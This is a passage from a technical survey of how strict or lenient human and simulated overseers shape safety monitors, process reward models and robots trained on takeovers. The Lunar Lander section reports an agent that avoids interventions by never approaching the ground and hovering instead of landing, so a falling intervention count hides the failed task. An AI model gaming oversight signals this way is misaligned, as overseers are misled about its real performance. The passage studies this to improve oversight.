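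F1 scores under the same overseer are only roughly comparable, because each kind of feedback leaves a somewhat different set of situations unseen. On unseen situations, corrections score 0.53 below random verdicts under the strict overseer but only 0.18 below under the lenient one. Demonstrations with verdicts score 0.54 below random verdicts under the strict overseer and 0.55 below under the lenient one. So leniency closed about two-thirds of the gap for corrections and none of the gap for demonstrations. That fits the researchers' explanation, because the threshold changes where a corrected agent goes but not where the overseer goes when it plays the game itself.

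Under the lenient overseer, the monitor trained on mismatches did better than the one trained on verdicts, even though mismatches are noisier labels. It scored 0.833 against 0.700 on random data and 0.274 against 0.152 on demonstrations. For demonstrations, Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that the overseer's review cleared most of the flags as harmless, leaving too few for the algorithm to estimate the share of blind spots properly. Something similar may have happened with the random data.

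### Whether the agent asked for help at the right time

In a further test, the agent played the altered game using what it had learned in the training version. Whenever the monitor predicted a blind spot, the agent asked the overseer for the best action and took it. The Flappy Bird results were:

| Feedback | Strict: reward | Strict: asks | Lenient: reward | Lenient: asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
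| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, verdicts | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

These figures are better than F1 for comparing the two overseers because the game's scoring doesn't depend on what the overseer considers acceptable. The results confirm this, since the reward for always asking was nearly identical under the two overseers, as was the reward for never asking. With corrections, the lenient overseer's monitor asked a third less often than the strict overseer's and earned a higher reward. It recovered 58% of the reward difference between never asking and always asking, compared with 52% for the strict overseer's monitor. This is the study's best evidence that leniency can improve a monitor, though the reward advantage is modest and the table has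 no error bars.

The lenient overseer also produced the worst result. An agent whose monitor learned from demonstrations with verdicts scored −373, below the −316 of an agent that never asked for help. In the demonstrations, the overseer flew low near copper pipes. The agent would have started the approach higher, though not yet dangerously high, and the lenient overseer judged this acceptable. The monitor learned that the start of the approach was safe, but it had no examples of flying high near copper because the overseer never did so. The agent therefore seldom asked for help, flew high and was penalized.

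This explains why the reward would be close to that of never asking, but not why it was 57 points lower. That difference may be due to chance. If a crash ends the game, occasional help might also have kept the bird in the air long enough to collect more penalties.

Leaving the false flags in place prevented the failure. With mismatches, the monitor treated every difference from the overseer as a warning, so the agent asked for help 23% of the time and scored −186. The same thing happened in Catcher. When a bad fruit is far away, the overseer moves away from it and the agent would move closer. The lenient overseer considers this harmless, but the mismatch still produces a flag, so the agent asks for help, moves away and never gets near the fruit. Because such flags are wrong by the overseer's own standard, the monitor had a low F1, but the agent still earned a good reward.

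In Catcher, agents trained on the lenient overseer's corrections asked for help less often than those trained on mismatches, but also earned less reward, because the overseer had kept the agent out of the most dangerous regions.

The researchers chose the monitor's cut-off so that unnecessary questions and missed failures counted equally. In Flappy Bird, a missed failure can lead to a loss of 100 points. They point out that a lower cut-off would have increased both the reward and the number of questions.

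### Overseers who act on their own leniency

So far the overseer has played perfectly, even when it was lenient about the agent's play. But people who tolerate second-best moves in others usually make them too. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) simulated this by having the overseer pick randomly from the moves it considered acceptable. This changes nothing for a strict overseer, which accepts only the best move. The researchers also varied the agent by stopping its training early in some runs. The table gives the results for Catcher with 50,000 labels from demonstrations. Label accuracy is the share of situations that Dawid-Skene classified correctly.

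| Overseer's play | Agent's training | Label accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Complete | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Imperfect | Complete | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Perfect | Cut short | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Imperfect | Cut short | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

Label accuracy almost doubled when the overseer played imperfectly, even though an imperfect overseer disagrees with the agent more often. With a perfect overseer, the agent and overseer always agree in safe situations on the left of the screen and sometimes differ harmlessly in those on the right. Dawid-Skene sorts the data into two groups without being told what the groups should mean. It separated situations that never had a mismatch from all the others, which put the harmless differences together with the blind spots. With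 an imperfect overseer, every situation has some mismatches and the blind spots have many more, so Dawid-Skene separated the blind spots from the safe situations. This takes plenty of data, and with few labels, accuracy was lower with the imperfect overseer than with the perfect one.

The monitor also became much better at ranking situations by danger. The area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.6 to 0.96. Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7 because Dawid-Skene had underestimated the share of blind spots. The monitor's cut-off depended on that estimate, so it was too high and the agent asked for help about half as often. When the researchers supplied the true share instead, the imperfect overseer's data led to a much higher reward than the perfect overseer's. In practice nobody knows the true share, so they tried using a third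 of the labels for perfect demonstrations to estimate it, and the rest for imperfect demonstrations to train the monitor. This also worked much better than imperfect demonstrations alone.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write in their abstract that relaxing both assumptions helped their models perform better. Label accuracy and F1 did improve, but the reward with an imperfect overseer and a partly trained agent was 17.7, well below the 44.9 of the original set-up.

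### How far the result carries

The two scores for corrections, 0.461 and 0.520, come from different tasks. The strict overseer's monitor had to find every situation in which the agent does less than its best, while the lenient overseer's had to find only the dangerous ones. Scoring the strict overseer's monitor by the lenient standard would have shown whether it had missed the dangerous situations or only some trivial ones, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not do this. The Flappy Bird rewards partly make up for the missing test, but they come from one game.

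The study also compares only two thresholds in each game, so it does not show whether a threshold between them would have beaten both. More leniency must start to do harm at some point, because an overseer that accepted everything would never correct the agent, and its monitor would learn nothing. The results do not show where that point lies.

More seriously, people may not apply a threshold to the value gap at all. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and could take over whenever they liked. The researchers estimated how good the robot's chosen action was relative to the best one at each moment, and this ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person had stepped in. People instead took over when the robot's prospects had stopped improving, or had worsened, over the last several steps. A simulated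 supervisor built on this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real users did, and agreed with those users better than one that reacted to the value gap of single actions.

If people supervised Catcher in this way, they would probably step in after the paddle had been drifting towards a bad fruit for a while. Some flags would then come after the agent's first mistake, and the earlier moves would pass as acceptable. Even a demanding person might produce data that resemble the lenient overseer's. But eight people are a small sample, and rewards in the robot tasks were sparse, so a single poor movement may have had little effect on the reward. In Catcher, one step under a bad fruit loses the agent 100 points, and people may well react to that at once.

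Real overseers also make mistakes, a possibility the 2018 study excluded. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) still defined a blind spot as a value gap above a threshold, but applied this rule to the human as well as the agent. They also handled harmless mismatches differently. A difference between the human's move and the agent's counted against the agent only if the situation contained a feature that the human appeared to rely on and the agent had learned to ignore. Otherwise, they treated the difference as random human error and labeled the agent's move safe. This filter requires no human review, but it works only when the agent has sensors that can detect the missing feature, and the agents in Catcher and Flappy Bird had none.

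According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human supervisor might be very strict in a task's safety-critical states and much less strict elsewhere. No single percentile can reproduce the behavior of an overseer who lets the paddle move freely across most of the screen but steps in early near a bad fruit.

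## When does leniency add label noise, and when does strictness?

Whether leniency or strictness adds label noise depends on how developers obtain the label. When they infer a failure because an action differs from the overseer's own, leniency adds noise, because a lenient overseer accepts many actions it would not have taken itself. When the overseer judges each action directly, the wrong labels cluster near the acceptance threshold, so their number depends on how many cases lie there.

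### How many labels a blurred overseer gets wrong

Suppose every output has a severity *x*, which the overseer perceives with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The overseer flags an output if its perceived severity is at least a threshold *t*. A label is wrong if the true and perceived severities fall on opposite sides of *t*. For an output at distance *u* from the threshold, this happens with probability Φ(−u/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The overseer is therefore wrong 50% of the time at the threshold, about 16% of the time one σ away, and about 2% of the time two σ away.

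Adding up these chances over all cases gives the total share of wrong labels. Nearly all the errors come from a narrow band around *t*, so the density of cases, *p*, is roughly constant where it matters, and

share of wrong labels ≈ p(t) × 2 ∫₀^∞ Φ(−u/σ) du = p(t) × 2σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.8 σ p(t)

Strictness affects the total only by moving *t* to where cases are more or less crowded. The table gives exact values for severities that follow a standard bell curve, with σ = 0.3. The approximation is off by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

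| Threshold *t* | Cases flagged | Labels that are wrong | Flags that are wrong | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (strict) | 83% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 17% | 5.8% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 2 (lenient) | 2.8% | 1.4% | 34% | 0.5% |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 removes most of the wrong labels, but a third of the remaining flags are wrong. The curve falls steeply at *t* = 2, so many more cases lie just below the threshold than just above it, and the blur moves more cases up across it than down. About 0.95% of all cases get a false flag, while only 2.3% are real failures. The strict overseer at −1 gives reliable flags, but a fifth of its passes are wrong.

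The false flags at *t* = 2 are near misses, with an average severity of about 1.76, which is higher than 96% of all cases. Flipping the same number of labels at random would make 38% of the flags wrong, and the false ones would fall mostly on ordinary, harmless outputs. That would probably harm a monitor more, since near misses only make the boundary it has to learn less precise.

Value gaps don't follow a bell curve, because a competent agent often makes the best move, which has a gap of exactly zero. Suppose the small, medium and large gaps among the hospital robot's 1,000 actions are 1, 4 and 30. An overseer with a blur of 2 who flags any gap that looks like 0.5 or more gets 346 labels wrong, including 241 flags on the best available moves. With a threshold of 5, the same overseer gets only 46 wrong, but all 46 are false flags, and they outnumber the 30 true ones.

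So strictness adds wrong labels when a fallible overseer judges value gaps directly, which is the reverse of what happens with mismatches. The simulated overseers of Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw every gap perfectly, so their experiment contained none of this noise. The calculation also assumes that overseers judge gaps of every size with the same amount of error. If people see grave harm more clearly than mild harm, a lenient threshold has a further advantage, because only the error in judging gaps near the threshold matters.

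### What a monitor can recover from such labels

Statisticians call an error instance-dependent when its probability varies from case to case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a doctor, who is more likely to mislabel a blurry X-ray than a clear one. It adds that difficulty also depends on how many cases lie near the decision boundary, which p(t) represents above. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the machine-learning literature treats label noise as uniform or purely random, although decades of research in other fields suggest that human error has structure.

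The simplest theory assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that this noise doesn't change the ranking of candidate models on average, so a developer with enough data can still choose the one that disagrees least with the labels. Massart noise lets the chance of a flip vary between cases but keeps it under a fixed bound below one half. A blurred overseer breaks that bound because a case on the threshold is equally likely to get either label. Tsybakov noise allows this and instead limits how many cases have a flip chance near one half. In the calculation above, that number is again proportional to σp(t).

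The most useful results for a safety monitor come from *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016). They proved that if the chance of a label being flipped depends only on the case and stays below one half, the best possible classifier is the same for the noisy labels as for the clean ones. They also considered noise that flips labels more often the closer a case is to the decision boundary, which they regard as a reasonable model of human annotators. Under some further conditions, this noise doesn't change the ranking of cases by risk.

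One experiment trained classifiers on handwritten sixes and sevens with some labels flipped in this way, then tested them on clean labels. A simple linear classifier was 98.7% accurate with 16% of the labels flipped, 94.5% with 30% flipped, and 68.7% with 45% flipped. An algorithm suited to the noise was 80.9% accurate with 45% flipped.

However, the first guarantee covers only a classifier that flags whatever is more likely than not to be a failure. Let η be the true probability that a case is a failure and *f* the chance of a flip. A developer who wants to flag every case with η above some cut-off *c* has to flag those whose noisy probability exceeds

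c + f(1 − 2c)

If *c* is one half, the second term is zero and the noise does no harm. Otherwise the right cut-off varies from case to case with *f*, which nobody knows. Safety monitors often need a low cut-off because a miss is worse than a false alarm. If a monitor has learned the lenient overseer's labels perfectly and flags every case the overseer would have at least a 20% chance of flagging, it will flag every case with severity above 1.75 instead of 2, which is 4.0% of cases instead of 2.3%. Menon and colleagues show that the same problem rules out any such guarantee for F1 and balanced accuracy.

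The theory also assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit them. Its bound on the monitor's extra errors contains the factor 1/(1 − 2f), taken at the largest *f*, and this factor grows without limit as cases approach the threshold. The bound therefore can't be used to estimate how much data a monitor would need to learn from a blurred overseer.

### A labeling cut-off put to the test

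Process reward models provide the clearest modern test of a labeling threshold. A process reward model scores each step of a language model's written solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to find mistakes, choose between solutions, or train the model that wrote them. Paying people to label every step is expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. They take the solution up to a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and count how many attempts reach the known answer. The overseer is then a program, and its strictness is the number of successes a step needs to pass.

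Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had language models write six to eight solutions to each. They generated eight completions from each step of every solution. They trained process reward models on 3 million examples, varying only how many of the eight completions had to reach the known answer for a step to be labelled correct.

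| Successes needed, out of 8 | Finding the wrong step (ProcessBench) | Choosing among 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 65.5 |
| 2 | 40.2 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 36.6 | 64.9 |
| 6 | 35.6 | 64.5 |
| 7 | 33.6 | 64.6 |
| 8 | 29.5 | 64.4 |

ProcessBench is a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, which are how often the model locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it recognizes that a solution has no errors. This score avoids the main weakness of the blind-spot experiment because the human labels in the test don't depend on the cut-off used to produce the training labels. Zhang and colleagues recommend the most lenient rule, under which a step passes if any attempt succeeds.

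A strict cut-off does badly because the model that finishes the solutions also makes mistakes. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that each attempt to finish it has a 30% chance of success. At least one of eight attempts will succeed 94% of the time, but all eight will succeed less than once in 10,000. Even at a 70% chance of success, the strictest rule, which requires all eight to succeed, would label the correct step wrong 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also discard every step after the first one labeled wrong, so mislabeling a correct step removes the rest of the solution from the training data.

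The success count measures how promising the position is for one particular model, rather than whether the latest step is correct, and raising the cut-off mostly selects for easy problems. This mismatch affects what the process reward model learns even under the lenient rule. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a model trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo examples recognized only 41% of the flawless solutions, while one trained on 264,000 human-labeled examples recognized 87%.

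The values in the right-hand column of the table differ little. They show the percentage of problems solved when the process reward model picks one of eight solutions, counting only the final answer. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9, slightly above the 64.9 for human labels, although on ProcessBench it scored well below, at 40.1 to 56.5. A simple majority vote among the eight solutions scored higher than either model, at 66.2.

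### The mistakes that the lenient rule lets through

A wrong step can also lead to a right answer, if the model finishing the solution corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer despite it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of recovering, a wrong step passes the one-in-eight test 34% of the time, and if the chance is 20%, it passes 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions that ended in the correct answer. They found faulty reasoning in 5% of the solutions to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and in 43% of the solutions to Omni-MATH, a much harder set.

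Sampling more attempts makes the rule even more lenient, though its wording stays the same. With 16 attempts, the wrong step with a 5% chance of recovery passes 56% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset of 3.2 million steps labeled this way, from problems that combine text and images. Only 3.6% of the steps were labeled wrong.

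Li and colleagues then trained models on different quarters of the data. The quarter with the lowest success counts contained 12.6% wrong steps and worked better than a random quarter, presumably because the model saw more failures. A quarter that favored solutions with both right and wrong steps worked better still, though it had slightly fewer wrong steps. Its passing steps also had more successes behind them. Li and colleagues conclude that a pass based on very few successes acts like a flipped label. They matched the full dataset's performance with a tenth of the data by selecting solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and had well-supported passes.

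The developers of GenPRM, a process reward model that reasons in words and runs code before judging a step, also found that many steps with at least one success were wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, therefore replaced the success rate with relative progress:

relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before it

A step that cuts the success rate from 80% to 20% has a relative progress of 0.25. The lenient rule would pass it, but a rule that requires at least 0.8 would flag it. On a hard problem, a step that takes the rate from 10% to 9% scores 0.9 and passes, although it would fail any strict cut-off on the success rate itself. Like the value gap, relative progress measures a step against the situation it was taken in, but it compares the step with the model's typical next step rather than the best one.

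Zhao and colleagues tried several cut-offs and tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, with one judgment per step and with eight combined.

| A step passes if | One judgment | Eight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt succeeds | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| Relative progress is at least 0.1 | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| Relative progress is at least 0.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| Relative progress is at least 0.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
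| Relative progress is at least 1.0 | 72.3 | 79.0 |

The best cut-off was fairly strict, but the strictest one lost most of the gain. Sampling error may explain why. Many sound steps barely change the chance of success, so their true relative progress is close to 1, and small errors in the estimates can push them below a cut-off of 1. If the true chance is 50% before and after a step, and each estimate uses 64 attempts, sampling error alone will fail the step about 46% of the time at a cut-off of 1, compared with about 11% at a cut-off of 0.8.

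The differences in the table are small, and Zhao and colleagues report no error bars. On OlympiadBench the lenient rule scored higher than the 0.8 rule, 73.2 to 72.2 with one judgment and 80.6 to 78.4 with eight. Their method also discards about half of the data by removing any solution where a separate language model disagrees with the labels. This probably removes many of the errors that a poor cut-off would cause.

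### Repairing the labels instead of moving the line

Such filtering can matter far more than the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where a large language model and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the first error. This removed half of their 3 million examples but raised the ProcessBench score from 40.2 to 66.5. Across the whole range of cut-offs, the score had varied by less than 11 points. The language model scored 61.2 when it judged the test solutions itself, so combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. Part of the gain comes from the language model's ability to spot mistakes.

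*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sought a remedy for label noise that needs no stronger judge. It compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones and found errors in both directions. When the model finishing the solutions could seldom solve a problem, it often failed to complete sound reasoning, so the labels placed the first error too early. A capable model repaired mistakes on problems it usually solved, so the labels placed the error too late. A fixed cut-off can therefore be too strict on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones, and switching to a stronger model makes the same cut-off more lenient.

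Their correction divides a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. They apply these graded labels to the last two steps before the apparent error, where a mistake is most likely to have slipped through, and keep pass-or-fail labels elsewhere. With 197,000 examples, the resulting model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of a model trained on human labels. (The paper's headline improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1, starts from an untrained model that merely received a request to find the errors.)

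More recent work addresses wrong passes and wrong flags separately. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether each successful attempt had succeeded by correcting the step in question. If so, they stopped counting that attempt in the step's favor. They then trained a process reward model on the corrected labels, replaced labels that differed sharply from the model's predictions with those predictions, and trained again. The model's score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second.

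Xie and colleagues justify the retraining by arguing that, once few wrong labels remain, a sharp disagreement between a label and the model's prediction is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction. Their own check of the labels makes this doubtful, because the first correction raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the pair of models they used to build the training set. About three labels in ten were still wrong, and if a model learns a systematic error from them, its predictions may match the wrong labels.

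Nearly all of the improvement was in locating errors. On OlympiadBench, the model found the first mistake in 35.8% of flawed solutions, up from 12.6%, but the share of flawless solutions it recognized hardly changed, from 60.1% to 60.5%. It still flagged about 40% of the flawless solutions to these hard problems, and a strict cut-off penalizes that kind of reasoning most.

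## What does a robot learn from a supervisor who steps in early or late?

When developers train a robot on its supervisor's takeovers, they treat a takeover as a sign of a problem and the absence of one as approval. How much approval it indicates depends on the supervisor's acceptance threshold. If a strict supervisor doesn't step in, the robot is probably doing almost as well as it could, whereas a lenient supervisor's not stepping in may only mean that nothing terrible has happened yet.

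### Labels from the timing of a takeover

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) built a training method for robot cars on the assumption that the supervisor regards some combinations of situation and action as good enough. The supervisor leaves the car alone while it stays within that set, even if they would have steered differently. When the car leaves the set, the supervisor takes over and drives it back.

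Suppose the car drives for 100 steps before the supervisor takes over, and the supervisor then needs 20 steps to return it to the middle of the track. The developers might label the car's first 90 steps "good enough" and its last 10 "bad". They treat the supervisor's 20 actions as demonstrations to copy. They may also label the first few of those 20 steps "bad", because the car was in a bad position when the supervisor took over.

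The car then learns a cost function Q(s, a), where a higher number means a worse action, subject to three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for every step labeled "good enough";
- Q(s, a) > B for every step labeled "bad";
- during a takeover, the supervisor's action costs less than any alternative.

B can be any number, since changing it only shifts the scale, and Spencer and colleagues set it to zero. The supervisor's strictness affects where the learned boundary lies by changing when they take over. The boundary lies near the middle of the track if the supervisor steps in whenever the car drifts from the middle, and near the edge if they wait until the wheels touch the grass. The first two conditions teach the car which side of the boundary it is on, but hardly anything about how good or bad a position is.

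An earlier method, HG-DAgger, trains a robot to copy the supervisor's actions during takeovers and ignores the rest of the driving. Spencer and colleagues argue that this teaches a car to recover from the edge of the track but not to stay away from it. When a human expert supervised real and simulated driving, their own method taught the car to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

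The method requires a guess about how many steps before the takeover the trouble began. Ten may be about right for an alert, strict supervisor. If the supervisor reacts late, the car may have gone wrong 40 steps before the takeover, and a ten-step guess would then label 30 steps of bad driving as acceptable.

### Three rules for when people step in

Human supervision is slow to collect, so researchers often simulate the supervisor, which requires a rule for when people intervene. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases this rule on the value gap between the robot's action and the one the supervisor would take. If the supervisor's action is better by more than δ, they step in with probability β. Otherwise they step in with probability 1 − β. With β at 0.95, the supervisor misses one in twenty of the actions that should trigger a takeover and interrupts one in twenty acceptable ones.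 The robot receives a reward of −1 for the action just before each takeover and 0 for every other action, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn to avoid takeovers.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add two considerations. Stepping in takes effort, and a supervisor usually has to decide before seeing what the robot will do. In their example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and in both cases they act on a prediction that the robot will hit it. The rule is

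P(step in) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Here a_h is the action the human would take, E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the same normal-distribution function as in the calculation for blurred overseers. A higher c raises the threshold even if the person's standards stay the same, so a nurse who has to cross the ward to reach the robot's controls will look more lenient than one standing beside it. A lack of intervention is also harder to interpret, because if the nurse expects the robot to turn left and it heads for the stairs instead, this rule predicts no takeover at that moment, however dangerous the stairs are.

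In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), the supervisor takes over when the total cost of the robot's actions over the last *w* steps exceeds a threshold, α. A single grave error can trigger an immediate takeover, but a long run of small errors can also exceed the threshold.

The table applies the three rules to the hospital robot, with every threshold (δ, c and α) set to 5. It assumes that the supervisor would choose the best move and correctly predicts the robot's move.

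| Robot's behavior | Value gap (δ = 5, β = 0.95) | Effort (c = 5) | Accumulated error (α = 5, w = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move with a gap of 4 | 5% chance | 16% chance | No takeover |
| One move with a gap of 30 | 95% chance | Almost certain | Immediate takeover |
| A gap of 1 at every step | 5% chance per step | Under 0.01% per step | Takeover at the sixth step |

A robot that is always slightly wrong therefore goes almost unchecked under the effort rule, while the accumulated-error rule soon catches it.

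There is little evidence about which rule people follow. Korkmaz and Bıyık generated the takeovers in their simulations with their own rule, so those results show only that the method works if people follow that rule. They also asked ten people to supervise a real robot arm as it tried to put a block through a tightly fitting hole. The effort rule predicted these people's takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or always predicting that nobody would step in. The researchers acknowledge that the rule accounts only for the present moment, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

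Teegavarapu and colleagues, whose eight participants tended to take over when progress stalled, also tested how well different rules predicted takeovers in human data they had set aside:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Value gap of the current action | 11% | 45% |
| Lack of recent progress | 18% | 61% |

The takeovers predicted by the value-gap rule were correct only slightly more often than chance. The progress rule did better, though the researchers had tuned it on human data. Even so, more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. Some of these predictions may only have been mistimed, since one made a few steps early would count as wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) had already described people stepping in when a robot has difficulty entering a bottleneck in the task,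 such as a tight insertion, and returning control once it is through. Experiments that vary δ therefore show the effects of a threshold that real supervisors apply only loosely.

### What remains when the robot avoids takeovers

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa worked out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* what a robot can learn if its only aim is to avoid takeovers. They describe a behavior by d(s, a), the share of time the robot spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the chance that the supervisor steps in at that point, then

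takeover rate = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The set of all possible behaviors forms a polytope, a flat-faced solid that may have many dimensions. The takeover rate is a weighted sum, so it always reaches its minimum on a face of the polytope. That face may be a single corner, an edge or a large flat side. A robot that learns to avoid takeovers ends up somewhere on this face, but the takeovers contain no information about where on it the robot should be.

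In the hospital crossing, the robot chooses among four moves, so a behavior is a set of four probabilities, and all possible behaviors fill a tetrahedron with one move at each corner. Going straight on is worth 10, going left 9, waiting 6 and taking the stairs −20. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 leaves only the "straight on" corner. A threshold of 2 leaves the edge between "straight on" and "left", which includes every mixture of the two. A threshold of 5 rules out only the stairs, leaving the triangular face between the other three corners.

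Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two behaviors that both keep takeovers to a minimum:

max ⟨d − d′, r\*⟩, over all d and d′ on the face

where r\* is the true reward. At the crossing this is 0 for the first supervisor, 1 for the second and 4 for the third. A smaller number means a more informative supervisor. If it is zero, avoiding takeovers is enough to find the best behavior on the face. If it is large, a robot can have a perfect record and still do the job badly.

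Over many steps, the losses can add up to far more than the threshold. Waiting at the crossing has a gap of 4, so the third supervisor accepts it, and accepts it again if the corridor is still crowded a few minutes later. The robot could wait all day and deliver nothing without any single decision exceeding the threshold.

A result in *RLIF* limits how large the total loss can be. If V is the total reward a policy can expect, the robot's shortfall from the optimum is at most

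min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

The first term is the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the supervisor's standard of judgment and that of the supervisor's own performance. In the second term, ε is how often the robot's action differs from the supervisor's, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.99, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the robot acts differently half the time. The highest possible total discounted reward is then 100. The second term is 5 when δ = 0.1 and 25 when δ = 0.5. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so a robot with a lenient supervisor may do much better, but only a strict supervisor can rule out a large loss.

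### The lander that never lands

To test the theory, Pronovost and colleagues trained robots in simulated tasks, with a simulated supervisor who pressed an emergency stop whenever the value gap exceeded a threshold B. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down safely on a pad, they set B to 1, 3 and 5 for supervisors of high, medium and low informativeness. RLIF, which learns only to avoid takeovers, did well under the strictest supervisor and worse as B rose. Their own method, RIFT, improved the lander's starting policy across the range. Its advantage over RLIF was greatest when the supervisor was lenient and the starting policy was good.

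Another test used a simple safety rule instead of the value gap. The supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. A craft can avoid intervention under this rule by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. Developers who judged the RLIF lander by its falling number of interventions would have thought training was going well.

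RIFT differs from RLIF in using a prior policy, which is whatever the robot could already do before supervised practice, for example from imitating demonstrations. It minimizes

takeover rate + ω × (difference from the prior policy)

With a small ω, the robot is trained first to avoid takeovers and then, among the behaviors that avoid them, to stay as close as possible to its prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that this amounts to a reward of log π₀(a|s) within those behaviors, where π₀(a|s) is the prior policy's probability of taking action a in state s. RLIF in effect gives zero reward within them, so it rewards a landing and a hover equally.

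The prior policy thus supplies the preferences that a lenient supervisor doesn't express, which helps only if the prior policy contains them. In one test, the researchers used a prior policy trained only on takeovers. It landed successfully in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate. They also prove that no method of choosing among the permitted behaviors is best for every possible reward. A lenient supervisor therefore has to rely on the robot's earlier training, because any bad habit the supervisor tolerates is likely to persist.

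A supervisor can also be stricter than the expert. When the researchers made the simulated supervisor object to descent speeds that the expert used, RIFT learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. Some of its landers missed on the first attempt and circled back for a second. The stricter rule changed how the lander landed but still allowed it to complete the task.

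Errors by the supervisor have different effects from a high threshold. The table shows the share of successful landings with several simulated faults:

| Supervisor's fault | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the moments that call for a takeover | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
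| Raises a false alarm in 95% of good flights | 38% | 85% |

RLIF's results varied a lot between runs, with margins of about 20 percentage points in most rows, so only its collapse at a delay of 32 steps is clear. RIFT tolerates missed takeovers because they weaken the penalty without changing which actions receive it. If the supervisor misses a share *p* of the moments at random, the average penalty for a bad action shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p). Raising the threshold removes the penalty for moderately bad actions altogether, and more data will not restore it. Given enough practice, a robot could therefore learn more from a strict but inattentive supervisor than from a lenient and attentive one.

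All of these supervisors were simulated. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulation because it is hard to control exactly when a person intervenes.

### Learning from late takeovers

Zhu and colleagues treat lateness and leniency as the same thing. A distracted supervisor lets more error accumulate before acting, just as a tolerant one does. Their example is a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

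Researchers used HG-DAgger to train Humanoid, a simulated human figure, on three datasets of equal size that differed in how quickly the supervisor took over. Humanoid is too difficult for people to control, so a program supplied both the takeovers and the corrections. The average reward was 4,165 with prompt takeovers, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. Because the datasets were the same size, the advantage of early takeovers did not come from having more data.

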